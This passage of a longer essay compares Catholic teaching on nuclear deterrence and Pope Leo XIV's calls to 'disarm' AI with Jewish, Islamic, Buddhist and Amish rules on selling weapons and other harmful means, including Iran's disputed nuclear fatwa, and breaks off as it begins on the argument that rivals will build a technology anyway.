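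### Whether a threat is as bad as the act

Other Catholics thought the bishops had been too lenient. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that anyone who threatens to destroy cities if attacked already has a conditional intention to kill innocent people. They argued that a government couldn't avoid this by bluffing, because even if the president had secretly decided never to fire, the deterrent would still need officers who were ready to obey the order.

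The French bishops had taken nearly the opposite view in November 1983. They held that threatening to use a weapon is morally different from using it, and that a country which disarmed might expose itself to blackmail. This distinction is fair, since a threat that works kills nobody. But it doesn't resolve the point about the officers, who must be willing to carry out the threat.

The main practical objection to nuclear disarmament is that it invites attack. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez largely accepted this, and admitted that the Soviet Union might come to dominate the West if the West alone gave up its nuclear weapons. They thought the West had to give them up anyway, because nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even to prevent a disaster. Few governments could follow that advice. The American bishops did not ask for unilateral disarmament, though they wanted each side to be willing to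 take some first steps. Their position was easier to follow, but it made the duty to disarm depend partly on what the other side did.

### Condemning possession

Well before Francis became pope, the Vatican had begun to say that nuclear deterrence was not leading to disarmament, the condition on which the Church had accepted it. In 2005 its delegation told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the Church had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure, and that deterrence was now preventing disarmament by driving the development of new weapons.

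Francis went further in a November 2017 address to a Vatican symposium on disarmament. Citing the catastrophic effects of any use and the risk of an accidental explosion, he said that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". In Hiroshima two years later, he called both using and possessing them immoral.

John Paul II's condition had not clearly failed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 15,000 in 2017, so much disarmament had taken place under deterrence. However, the nuclear states were modernising the weapons they kept, and none had a timetable for reaching zero. Without plans for further steps, deterrence was hard to call a step on the way to disarmament.

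Francis's own reasons also fit the view that possession was always wrong, rather than becoming wrong when disarmament stalled. Nuclear weapons would have had catastrophic effects in 1982 too, and accidents were already possible. If the 1982 permission simply lapsed, deterrence could become acceptable again once governments resumed serious disarmament, which would be impossible if possession is immoral in itself. The 2005 statement supports the view that the permission lapsed, while Francis's language in Hiroshima supports the view that possession is inherently immoral.

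People who fear that disarmament invites attack often point to Ukraine. In 1994 it agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. The example is imperfect because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine had no working deterrent to give up. But Ukraine's experience has probably made other governments less willing to disarm.

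Condemning possession is compatible with giving states time to dismantle their weapons. The Vatican ratified the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on the day it opened for signature. A nuclear state that joins must take its weapons out of service immediately, but has up to ten years to destroy them. This makes disarmament more orderly but doesn't fully answer the objection, since the state would have no usable deterrent from the start, even if its rivals kept theirs.

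Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) continues Francis's line. Leo calls the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence "erroneous", though he concedes that the 2017 treaty may remain largely symbolic without the major nuclear powers. He also argues that deterrence is more fragile than it was in the Cold War because more parties are involved. Today's nine nuclear states have 36 relationships to keep stable, compared with one between two rivals. This is a good reason to doubt that deterrence will work indefinitely, but it doesn't show that a state would be safer if it disarmed alone.

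### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican set out its position on AI at length in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025 with Francis's approval. Most of the note explains how human intelligence differs from artificial intelligence. On war, it argues that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It adds that these weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that force should be a last resort, and that they could set off an arms race. It also calls for serious attention to some AI researchers' fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival.

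The note repeated Francis's call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. He had told G7 leaders in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes this sentence as part of the Church's long-held position. John Paul II had been willing to tolerate deterrence while governments negotiated, but Francis did not extend the same toleration to autonomous weapons.

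Leo XIV became pope in May 2025. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines, according to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster.

### What "disarming" AI means

*Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo XIV presented on 25 May 2026, credits technology with greatly improving people's lives and describes AI as a valuable tool that needs vigilance. But it denies that AI is morally neutral, because every system embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, Leo XIV believes that technology takes on the character of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it".

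Leo XIV argues that people must judge a system's design as well as its uses. Suppose a welfare office uses software that rejects certain applicants and gives them no way to appeal. The software is unjust even if the officials use it as its makers intended. This argument supports a right of appeal, and rules about who is accountable for each decision, more directly than it supports a ban.

He also defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" on the grounds that laws, safeguards and public understanding develop more slowly than the technology. This resembles Collingridge's control dilemma. But delay can also do harm, which the encyclical doesn't estimate, and the case for going slowly is much stronger for some uses than for others. If a hospital waits two years to use a reliable cancer-detecting program, patients it could have saved may die, whereas an employer loses very little by waiting that long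 to let software reject job applicants.

The encyclical also does not accept that developers can solve the problem by building good values into their systems. If a few companies alone choose those values, their moral views will govern everyone who uses the systems. Leo XIV wants the public to be able to discuss and challenge the choice.

He defines disarmament in paragraph 110. To disarm AI is to free it from an "armed" competition, economic and cognitive as well as military, in which companies and states race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets to dominate. It also means rejecting the idea that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and freeing the technology from monopoly. He says expressly that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology, and that regulation alone is insufficient.

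This is much broader than disarmament in the ordinary sense, such as South Africa's dismantling of its bombs. Under paragraph 110, a company could disarm without deleting any of its models if it left the race and let the public examine its decisions.

Two of the aims may conflict, because governments often break a monopoly by letting in competitors, and more competitors could speed up the race. Leo XIV proposes managing data as a common good, which offers a partial solution because it would reduce the power of the largest companies without creating new rivals to them. He doesn't explain who would manage the data.

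Openness can also conflict with safety. The encyclical calls for AI to be accessible, which is reasonable for most uses. But if a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, giving everyone access would spread a destructive capability. Müller had a similar fear about dangerous information on the internet. A dangerous model may therefore need more public control and less public access.

### Rules for AI in war

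The encyclical's rules for war are stricter than its rules for AI in general. Paragraph 198 forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The argument is that moral judgement is more than calculation because it requires a conscience, personal responsibility and the ability to recognise another human being as a person. A machine would lack these even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

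Many consequentialists would reject this argument. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, they would say that saving those lives matters more than having a conscience make the decision. Leo XIV also argues that automation makes wars faster and more impersonal, and so easier to start. This might persuade consequentialists, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians in each battle could still kill more in total if it led to more battles. But the argument depends on a prediction, which evidence could support or contradict.

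Paragraph 199 gives three criteria for judging AI in war. The first is personal responsibility, meaning investigators must be able to identify the people who designed, trained, authorised and used a system. The second is time for moral judgement, because speed should never be the overriding aim in an irreversible decision. The third is the protection of civilians, whom targeting systems must not confuse with combatants.

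Suppose a program gives an officer a list of 100 people to attack and she approves it in ten minutes. Investigators would know whom to hold responsible, so the attack might meet the first criterion. But she would have had six seconds to consider each person, which is hardly enough to judge whether someone should die, and she could not have checked that the list contained no civilians. A rule that only required a human to approve each attack would have allowed this one.

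Paragraph 200 sets requirements based on the criteria. People must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made. The decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Governments must also agree on a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) presents these requirements as a new framework for limiting technology in war.

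The encyclical doesn't specify how much time is enough, and the requirement to reconstruct decisions could be very demanding. Elsewhere Leo XIV notes that developers grow AI systems rather than building them piece by piece, and that much of how they work inside remains unknown. Armies could probably not use today's most capable models if they had to explain every step inside them, but they could comply fairly easily if they only had to record what the model recommended and who approved it. The word "opaque" in the same paragraph favours the stricter reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

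Ukraine's experience is the most serious practical challenge to the Church's warnings about AI in war. The Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026) reported Leo XIV's speech alongside Ukraine's announcement that robots alone had captured a Russian position. President Zelensky said that sending robots into the most dangerous areas had saved lives more than 22,000 times. The encyclical's rules would allow many of these robots, such as those that carry supplies and those that fire only when an operator decides. The argument that such machines make war easier to start is also weaker against a country defending itself, because it did not start the war.

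### The standing duty and the conditional one

Pope Leo XIV has stated two different duties about AI. One, from his address of 25 May, is that every great technical power must be accompanied by "adequate moral discernment and public control". This standing duty would apply even to a harmless technology if it were powerful enough.

The conditional duty appears in the Pope's address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, quotes the Pope in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) as saying that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" AI's applications. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of AI, organised the meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

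| Duty | Trigger | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every great technical power under moral discernment and public control | None, since the duty always holds | Nothing |
| Reject an application of AI | "When necessary", which the address does not define | Not stated |
| Keep lethal decisions under human control | None, since the duty always holds | Nothing |

The verbs go from mildest to strongest, from guiding a technology to changing it to rejecting it. This order suggests that "when necessary" works like the legal test of necessity, and that people should reject an application only if no milder measure would remove the harm. On this reading, the welfare office could keep its software if it added a proper appeal, but would have to give it up if nobody could make it fair.

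According to Marcus, the Pope also said in the address that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes close to making the loss of control, or even the prospect of it, a reason to reject a system. But people can dispute what counts as "adequately" much as they can dispute the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

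The duty concerns particular applications rather than AI as a whole, so a government could fulfil it by banning autonomous weapons and leaving medical software unrestricted. The duty would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of applications and whose capabilities may make it dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

The address doesn't name anyone to decide when rejection has become necessary. Leo XIV seems aware of the problem, because he called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions and repair harm. Such institutions could give someone other than a weapon's owners the authority to find that a moral condition had failed, which no one had under the nuclear condition.

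In the same address, Pope Leo gave "disarmed" a narrower meaning than in May. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he tied the word to human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force, and urged states meeting in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty could achieve disarmament in this sense, though it could not easily abolish a mentality of competition.

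### How far the nuclear comparison goes

On 25 May, Leo XIV said that AI, like nuclear weapons, needs to be disarmed and, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. The comparisons are apt because both technologies are dual-use. They also explain how he can call for disarmament without asking anyone to give up AI.

The closest similarity between nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence is the race to develop them. Each competitor fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and its efforts to prevent this give the rival the same fear. Both technologies also put great power in a few hands. Both can leave people very little time to make an irreversible decision, whether the warning comes from a radar screen or from a program that selects targets.

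Nuclear weapons and AI differ first in purpose. Francis could condemn the possession of nuclear weapons without depriving anyone of electricity or medical isotopes, because a bomb is a separate object made to destroy. Schools and hospitals use general-purpose AI models, so condemning possession of those models would condemn them too. The duty to reject AI therefore has to apply mainly to particular uses and to models with especially dangerous capabilities.

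A nuclear deterrent is supposed to work without being fired, which is why John Paul II could tolerate keeping the weapons while the Church condemned using them to destroy cities. AI provides benefits only when people use it, so keeping it without using it is not a realistic compromise. Leo XIV permits no interim period of toleration for autonomous weapons.

Compliance is also harder to check for artificial intelligence than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors in South Africa could weigh uranium to see whether any was missing, but a computer program can be copied while the original stays in place. A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack might need only a software update to attack by itself, and it would look the same afterwards. The difference is smaller for frontier models, because training one takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could in principle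 monitor.

States own all nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. According to the encyclical, some of these companies have more resources and more capacity to act than many governments. A treaty can bind these companies only if governments turn it into national law and enforce it.

These differences make the history of the Church's nuclear judgement more relevant. The Church took 35 years to move from John Paul II's conditional tolerance to Francis's condemnation, and Leo XIV warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. A condition on AI would be useless if it took that long to enforce, so it would need a clear test and a date for review.

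### The dispute over just war

Paragraph 192 of the encyclical barely concerns AI, but it may contain the sentence Catholics contest most. It calls the theory of just war "outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, while keeping the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The theory, which goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, sets conditions that a war must meet to be morally acceptable. The 1992 Catechism of the Catholic Church requires that the damage done by the aggressor be lasting, grave and certain, that other means have failed or would fail, that there be serious prospects of success, and that fighting not cause greater evils than it removes.

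Francis doubted just war theory before Leo XIV did, writing in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) that the power of modern weapons had made its criteria very difficult to invoke. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had recently invoked the theory, and that Leo had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran.

Defenders of the theory replied to this kind of criticism well before 2026. The American Catholic writer George Weigel argued in "Moral Clarity in a Time of War" (2003) that the tradition begins with a government's duty to protect its people and uphold justice, not with a presumption against violence. On his view, a pope who keeps only a narrow right of self-defence omits some of a government's duties, which may include defending victims of aggression in other countries.

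A simpler reply is that misuse of a test is not a reason to abandon it. If a government claims that an unnecessary war is just, a critic can use the theory to show that the claim is false, for example by pointing out that the government had not tried diplomacy first. Without such criteria, the critic would find it harder to say what was wrong with the government's argument.

Leo XIV seems to need the just war criteria himself. In paragraph 197 he objects to autonomous weapons because they violate the principle that force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He later laments that governments treat proportionality and respect for civilian lives as naïve relics. These are all familiar parts of just war theory, and the American bishops relied on the same ideas when they set conditions on deterrence in 1983. He appears to reject the theory's use as a licence for war but keep its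 limits on when and how anyone may fight. Defenders of the theory could accept much of that position, though they would probably object to calling the theory outdated.

### Reactions from outside the Church

Some of the Pope's warmest supporters are secular researchers. Marcus considers him by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders and endorses all five points of the October address. People who support the Pope's general aims could still disagree on harder questions, such as which applications to reject.

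Some investors have been hostile. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter that strongly supports the Pope, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered an earlier appeal for moral discernment with a mocking meme, which he then deleted. It also reports that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said the Pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". Neither response is an argument, but Thiel's suggests a worry that a moral appeal will slow down the countries that listen to it and help those that don't. Critics of nuclear disarmament had a similar fear in the 1980s.

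A milder criticism is that the appeal won't work. Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI* notes that other groups have failed to slow AI down, and predicts that the Pope's letter will get the companies' attention but fail too. The companies' pauses in training later in 2026 don't refute the prediction of failure, since they followed incidents, not moral appeals.

The Pope cannot force a company or a state to obey him, and he has tried to persuade people who have more power. In August 2026 he told a network of Catholic legislators that AI is "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*). The following month he said that people "can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen" (Peterson, 2026, *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*).

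## Jewish, Islamic, Buddhist and Amish rules on harmful means

Leo XIV asked people to reject applications of AI "when necessary" but did not define necessity. Older religious rules about weapons, poison and wine are often more exact, because rabbis and jurists had to tell a merchant whether he could sell a particular item to a particular customer. None of these rules was written for nuclear weapons or AI, so applying them to either extends the doctrine.

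### Selling weapons in the Talmud

The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, deals with arms sales in the tractate *Avodah Zarah* (15b–16a). The discussion starts from an older rule against selling idolaters bears, lions or anything else that could injure the public. The rabbis extended this rule to selling or even sharpening weapons. They also forbade such sales to a Jewish bandit, and to a Jew suspected of reselling to idolaters.

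The rule originally applied to buyers because of the group they belonged to, since the rabbis assumed that idolaters were likely to shed blood. It covers the bandit and the reseller because of their probable conduct, which is a much easier basis to defend today. An official who refuses to license a rifle sale because the buyer will probably pass the rifles to a militia reasons in much the same way.

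The rabbis disagreed about whether Jews could sell shields. Some forbade it because a man who has lost his other weapons may kill with his shield. Others allowed it because they expected him to run away, and the Talmud sides with them. One rabbi also forbade selling blocks of iron, which buyers could forge into weapons. Jews did sell hoes and axes, which could be reforged the same way, so Rav Zevid explained that the ban meant Indian iron, which the medieval commentator Rashi says smiths used only for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual-use materials similarly when it treats the type of chemical as evidence of its purpose.

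According to the same passage, Jews in Babylonia were selling weapons anyway. Rav Ashi, who taught there around the year 400, explained that they sold to the Persians, "who protect us". Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, included this exception in his law code, along with the permission to sell shields. The exception is sensible, since a community that disarms its defenders may not survive, but it does not account for the people the weapons would be used against. Many other Jews lived in the Roman Empire, Persia's main enemy.

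Jewish law also contains a general duty to save life, which overrides nearly every other commandment, including the Sabbath, and can support restriction. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off, and Maimonides applied this to every deadly hazard on a person's property. The biblical rule sets a design standard for roofs rather than banning them.

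The same duty can count against restricting a technology that saves lives. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, limited this argument when asked whether doctors could dissect a corpse to learn how to treat a disease. He would allow it only if a patient with the disease was at hand, because otherwise people could justify any research by saying it might eventually save somebody. The parapet rule, by contrast, protects future visitors whom nobody can name. Concluding that Jewish law gives more weight to unknown victims than to unknown beneficiaries would extend both rules beyond their original cases, and later rabbis have read Landau's condition more loosely, for example during epidemics.

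### Blocking the means in Islamic law

Islamic jurists have a maxim that "harm must be removed". Shaham (2020), in *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, traces it to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that forbids both causing harm and returning it. According to the Yaqeen Institute, an American centre for Islamic research, this principle can limit otherwise lawful conduct. Because removing one harm can cause another, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s added that nobody may remove a harm by causing a similar one, and that people should tolerate a private harm to avert a public one.

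A more specific doctrine, *sadd al-dhara'i* or "blocking the means", forbids a lawful act when it leads to something unlawful. *The Tenth Source*, an English account of the doctrine in the Maliki school of law, cites the Quran's ban on cursing idols (6:108) as a basis. Even if a believer curses an idol out of sincere devotion, the act is wrong because the idol's worshippers might then curse God. This is nearly the reverse of the doctrine of double effect, which excuses some bad results if the intention is good. But jurists differ on how much intention matters. Salleh, Kashim and colleagues (2019), in *Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara’i‘ (Blocking the Means) in Shafi‘iyya School*, note that the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim gave it much more weight.

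Al-Shatibi, a Maliki jurist in fourteenth-century Granada, graded means by how likely they are to cause harm.

| Likelihood of harm | Al-Shatibi's example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Digging a well just inside the door of a dark house | Forbidden, and the digger must compensate the victim |
| Rare | Digging a well where people don't normally walk | Allowed |
| Probable | Selling weapons during civil war, or grapes for wine | Forbidden |
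| Frequent but not probable | Credit sales that may hide a loan at interest | Disputed |

Al-Qarafi, who worked in Egypt a century earlier, had sorted means into three classes. Everyone agrees that some are forbidden, such as digging a well in a public road or poisoning food, and that others are allowed, such as growing grapes, even though somebody may turn them into wine. The schools disagree about the rest, including credit sales.

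Al-Qarafi's grape grower doesn't know how his grapes will be used, and most people eat or dry them, whereas al-Shatibi's grape seller knows that his customer will make wine. Likely use matters for weapons too. A sword merchant in peacetime may be supplying travellers who want to protect themselves, but once a civil war starts, his next customer will probably use the sword on a neighbour. The outbreak of war therefore triggers the restriction, even though the sword is the same.

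Jurists have disagreed even about selling grapes to a winemaker. *Fiqh of Contemporary Transactions*, an Arabic work on commercial law, reports that Sufyan al-Thawri, an eighth-century jurist, allowed the sale outright, reasoning that the Quran permits trade and that grapes are clean and useful. The Hanbali school and most other scholars forbid it.

The schools' dispute over certain credit sales is largely about the burden of proof, as is the later argument between weak and strong versions of precaution. In these sales, a merchant sells goods for ten dirhams, payable in a month, and immediately buys them back for five in cash. The merchant has the goods again, and the customer has five dirhams now and owes ten. Malik, who founded the Maliki school, forbade such sales because they so often hide interest. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i, who founded two other schools, allowed them because they held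 that a lawful act stays lawful until harm is at least probable.

Al-Shafi'i also held that judges must go by what a contract says, because only God knows what people secretly intend. In *Does the Shafi’i school use Sadd al-Dharia’ as a source of law?*, Carr answers that it does not. Salleh and colleagues reply that the school follows the doctrine indirectly, for instance when it forbids selling weapons to enemies. The difference matters less for weapons than for loans, because the probable result is obvious in wartime.

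Al-Shatibi's grades measure how likely a harm is but not how bad it would be. A technology with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing a million people would rarely cause harm, so on a literal reading it would be lawful. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995), a resolution by a body of jurists from Muslim countries, partly fills this gap. It forbids a means that definitely or usually leads to evil, or whose likely harm exceeds its benefit. But it also allows a means that rarely leads to evil, and it does not rank these tests. A technology that risks a rare catastrophe could therefore meet the test for permission and, if "likely harm" means expected harm, the test for prohibition too.

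The doctrine also lets jurists "open" a forbidden means if it averts a greater harm. Paying rebels is normally unlawful because it strengthens them, but a community may pay them to free captives. A community too weak to defend itself may also pay a hostile state not to attack. Someone could therefore use the same doctrine to answer an Islamic legal argument against a weapon, by arguing that the weapon prevents something worse.

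### Iran's ruling against nuclear weapons

That argument is now going on in Iran. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader until an American and Israeli strike killed him on 28 February 2026, declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. Officials called this a fatwa, a jurist's opinion on religious law. People disagree about when he issued it, what it covers and whether it still binds anyone.

Ynet's *‘Nuclear fatwa is dead’* reports that Iran dates the nuclear fatwa to the mid-1990s, while *Məsud Pezeşkian* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes an oral fatwa of October 2003. According to ScheerPost's *The Bomb and the Ayatollah* (2026), some critics say that no formal written fatwa ever existed and that diplomats later presented the last paragraph of a 2010 message to a disarmament conference as a fatwa.

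The scope of Khamenei's ruling on nuclear weapons matters more than its date. If he banned only their use, Iran could keep an arsenal as a deterrent without breaking the ruling, a position rather like the one John Paul II tolerated in 1982. The wording that Ynet quotes forbids their *use*. But Israel National News' *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* recalls that in August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that Islam also prohibited producing and stockpiling them. Khamenei's website, quoted in The National's *Did Ali Khamenei’s ‘nuclear fatwa’ die with him?* (2026), condemned building as well as using them.

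Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, reads Khamenei's fatwa narrowly, saying that officials falsely presented a ban on using the bomb as a ban on the bomb itself. Ahram Online's *By killing Khamenei, the US/Israel killed his ban on nukes* reports that many analysts thought the fatwa sincere and consistent with Islamic law. Both could be right, since ScheerPost notes that Khamenei sometimes ruled out developing and stockpiling nuclear weapons and at other times seemed to allow it. Even a sincere ruling is a poor basis for a treaty if it has no settled text, because nobody can say exactly what would violate it.

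Khamenei's death also raised the question of whether the ruling had lapsed. Shabtab News' *What Happens to Khamenei’s Nuclear Fatwa After His Death* (2026) explains that a fatwa depends on the authority of a living jurist and need not bind anyone after he dies, whereas a governmental decree stays in force until a later leader changes it. Naqvi, in *The atomic fatwa*, adds that a dead jurist's existing followers may keep observing his rulings, but new followers cannot adopt them. Iran had always presented the ban as a fatwa, which made it sound more like a matter of conscience to foreigners but also made it less likely to outlast Khamenei.

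Some Iranian officials had claimed the ban could not change. In 2025 Ali Larijani, then an adviser to Khamenei, warned that an American attack might force Iran to build a bomb. The culture minister replied that the fatwa rested on "foundational and immutable principles of Islam", according to Iran Front Page's *Iran’s Culture Minister Rejects Larijani’s Remarks On Nuclear Fatwa*. If he was right, Khamenei's death should not affect the ban, because any competent jurist would reach the same conclusion from those principles.

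Others now treat the ban as conditional. Mynet's *İran’da din adamlarından 'nükleer silah' için fetva çağrısı!* reports a letter in which clerics from Qom, Mashhad, Isfahan and elsewhere asked the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, to review the fatwa. They argued that rulings can change with time and place, and they cited the duty to prevent and remove harm as an argument for the bomb. That argument works only if a bomb would prevent more attacks than it provoked. Advocates of restraint in Iran expect severe retaliation, according to The National, while their opponents point to North Korea, whose government has survived. The maxim against harm cannot settle this disagreement about what would happen if Iran built a bomb.

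Pressure for change grew in late 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for Iran to revise its defence doctrine and consider withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026). El Comercio's *Crecen en Irán los llamados a desarrollar el arma nuclear* adds that several Friday prayer leaders had joined the calls, and that inspectors had lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Ten days later a senior general said that the religious ruling might change with circumstances, but that only qualified jurists could decide.

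The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine* quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that Iran's nuclear doctrine "has not changed" so far, and notes that Mojtaba Khamenei has issued no decree overturning his father's ruling. He has not publicly reaffirmed it either. More than nine months after the war began, a clerical society in Qom declared him a *marja*, a jurist of the highest rank, according to Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months*. That strengthens his claim to issue his own fatwa, though other senior clerics can still disagree with it.

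### Buddhist traders

Early Buddhist texts contain a much simpler rule. In the *Anguttara Nikaya* (5.177), the Buddha says that lay followers should not trade in weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants or poisons. Buddhists call such work wrong livelihood, the opposite of the right livelihood in the eightfold path.

The only condition is that a follower makes a living from the trade. The discourse has no exception for a careful dealer or a peaceful customer, so a follower may not sell swords even to guards who will probably never draw them. The trader does not have to predict how the weapons will be used, and cannot justify a sale by saying that somebody else would make it anyway. But the rule treats arming a murderer the same as arming his intended victims.

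The rule applies to traders and does not require rulers to disarm. Early texts describe the ideal king as travelling with an army he never needs to use. But in another discourse the Buddha reluctantly tells a professional warrior that a man who dies in battle intent on killing can expect to be reborn in hell. A Buddhist king may therefore have an army that no devout Buddhist should supply, and the texts do not resolve this tension.

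Alcohol is another trade on the list. In 2005 thousands of Thai Buddhists, including monks, protested when the maker of Chang beer planned to sell shares on the Bangkok stock exchange. The company listed its shares in Singapore the next year instead, and Thais went on buying the beer. The protesters had turned a rule about their own livelihoods into a demand on a public institution, as does a Buddhist who calls for a ban on AI weapons.

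### The Amish telephone

The Amish, a Christian group who live mostly in rural North America, decide about technologies one at a time. Each church district of roughly 20 to 40 families follows an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules, which its members review twice a year before communion. They often cite Paul's instruction not to be "conformed to this world" (Romans 12:2). They usually restrict a technology because it damages the community, for example by weakening ties between neighbours, even if it physically hurts nobody.

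Diane Zimmerman Umble's *Holding the Line* (1996) and Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* describe how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, dealt with the telephone. A few families installed phones in their homes in the early 1900s. Other members complained that phones encouraged gossip and drew families towards the outside world, and by about 1910 the church had banned them from homes. Some families left the church around that time, partly over telephones.

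The church had not forbidden members to make calls, and some kept using neighbours' phones. In the 1930s several families asked for a shared phone, mainly to reach a doctor in an emergency. The church allowed one in a small shed away from the houses, so members could still call for help but would not chat on the phone during dinner. In the legal terms used for other restrictions, the shed was a less restrictive measure that gave most of the same protection.

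This method avoids much of the control dilemma, because a district watches a technology while only a few families depend on it. Regular review of the rule by members is another advantage. But the method works because the group is small and the mistakes are reversible. A family can remove a telephone, whereas a trial of an engineered virus might seriously harm people who never joined it. The restriction also binds only members, and the Amish could refuse home telephones without worrying that a rival group would gain a military advantage by using them.

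### Likelihood, user and judge

| Rule | Likelihood of harm | Identity of the user | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud on arms sales | Matters mainly as a judgement about the buyer | Usually decisive | Rabbis set the rule and sellers apply it |
| Blocking the means | Decisive, though schools disagree about frequent harm | Evidence of the likely result | Jurists |
| Wrong livelihood | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The trader |
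| Amish practice | Members observe the effects | The effect on the whole community matters | The local church |

Suppose a company makes small engines that farmers put in crop-spraying drones and armies put in attack drones. A rabbi following the Talmud would ask who wants to buy them, and might allow a sale to the army that defends the town. A Maliki jurist might refuse a buyer if three in ten such buyers used the engines for murder, while a follower of Abu Hanifa might refuse only if murder was the probable result. The Buddhist rule would forbid making attack drones but perhaps not engines, which aren't clearly weapons. An Amish district would care less about the sale than about how drones affected its own farms, although the Amish also refuse military service.

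The rules that depend on the user work best when sellers know their customers, and work badly for anything that strangers can copy, because publishing a dangerous design in effect supplies it to bandits too. Al-Shatibi's grades handle this better, since a jurist can ask what will probably happen once everyone has the design. But the jurist has to forecast the consequences, and the Buddhist rule is the only one of the four that a person can follow without knowing anything about them.

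### Religious statements on AI

Religious bodies have begun to apply such ideas to AI, though mostly in general terms. In May 2025 the Fiqh Academy adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence*. *Faith & Technology*, an unofficial guide to religious positions on AI, quotes the resolution's default ruling that developing and using AI is permissible. Read with the Academy's 1995 resolution on blocking the means, this default would not cover any use of AI that usually leads to evil or whose likely harm exceeds its benefit. This reading is an inference from the two documents, not an established ruling.

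The Academy's members also praised the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), which 53 member countries of ICESCO, an Islamic cultural organisation, had approved in March 2025. Government approval gives the charter political weight but does not make its principles religious law.

Some religious figures have signed a secular document with more definite conditions. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed it. The statement is more specific than most religious declarations about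 what to ban and when to lift the ban, but it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

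## Whether rivals' conduct excuses a failure to restrict

A ban on superintelligence would restrain only the developers who obeyed it. People who build dangerous technologies often cite their rivals as a reason to carry on, and their argument has three premises:

1. If we don't build it, others will build it anyway.
2. So our restraint would prevent no harm, and we would lose the benefits of having the technology.
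3. We have a duty to restrain ourselves only if our restraint prevents harm.

If all three are true, they have no duty to restrain themselves. Governments have long argued this way about weapons, and AI companies now use a version of the argument.

### Whether others will build it anyway

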